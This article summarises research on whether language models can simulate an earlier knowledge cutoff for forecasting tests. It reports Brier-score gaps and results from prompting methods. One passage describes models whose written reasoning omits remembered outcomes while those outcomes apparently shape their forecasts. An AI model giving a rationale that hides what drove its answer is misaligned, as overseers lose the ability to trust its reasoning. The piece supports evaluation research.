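Waiting for new events is slow, so researchers have tried telling a model to pretend that its knowledge ends earlier. If this worked, a developer could test the June 2026 model on any election from 2024 by giving it a cutoff in 2023.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested the idea in January 2026 with nine models and 470 forecasting questions from Metaculus. Some had been settled before every model's real cutoff and the others after. The researchers told the models to use only information available before 1 January 2023. If the models had followed this instruction, they would have forecast both groups equally well.

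The models did much better on the questions whose answers they had learned. The instruction to suppress this knowledge removed 48% of the difference in Brier scores between the two groups. It worked best for business questions, where it removed 91%, and worst for politics and international affairs, where it removed 33%. Knowledge of heavily reported events is probably harder to suppress because the model has learned it from so many documents.

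Two checks count against the explanation that the later questions were harder. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones (lower is better), while the models' average rose from 0.11 to 0.24. The researchers also compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024, which fell after GPT-5.1's cutoff but largely before DeepSeek-V3.2's. GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek scored 0.136, although the two did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen.

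Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the problem. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, more than 98% of it contained no explicit reference to anything after the pretend cutoff, yet the forecasts were too good. Models trained for reasoning made slightly fewer such references but had a larger remaining difference, 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the others. They may have used the remembered outcome to choose a forecast and then written an argument that led to it.

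Better prompts help models keep to a pretend cutoff date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) added two short steps before the answer. The model first states its pretend cutoff in a sentence, then recalls relevant facts from before that date, with their years. The table shows how often three models chose the right answer to multiple-choice questions about what would have followed if later events were unknown.

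| Model | Cutoff instruction alone | With step-by-step reasoning | With both recall steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 33% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 25% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62% | 61% | 70% |

Asai and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning brings up facts from after the pretend cutoff, which then influence the answer. The recall steps are short enough to avoid much of this. Even so, the models failed on 30% to 41% of the questions. All of them could answer the questions correctly without the cutoff, so missing knowledge didn't cause the failures.

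The researchers also built a test from 900 historical events, from the thirteenth century to the present. They set the pretend cutoff between zero and nine years before each event and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. The two recall steps raised Llama 3.3's success rate from 72% to about 90%. But the correct answer was always "No", so a model that denied everything would have scored 100%. "No" would also be the wrong reply from a model with a real cutoff, which should say that it has no record of the event and that the event may have happened since.

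A pretend cutoff therefore can't replace questions about events the model really hasn't seen. Moving today's date forward is a safer shortcut, because the model doesn't have to forget anything. The developer can put 5 December 2026 in one prompt and 5 December 2028 in another, ask who runs Corrick Instruments, and check whether the model is more cautious with the later date. Nobody knows yet who will run the company in 2028, but the developer can still check whether the model adds "as of June 2026" to Pickett's name.
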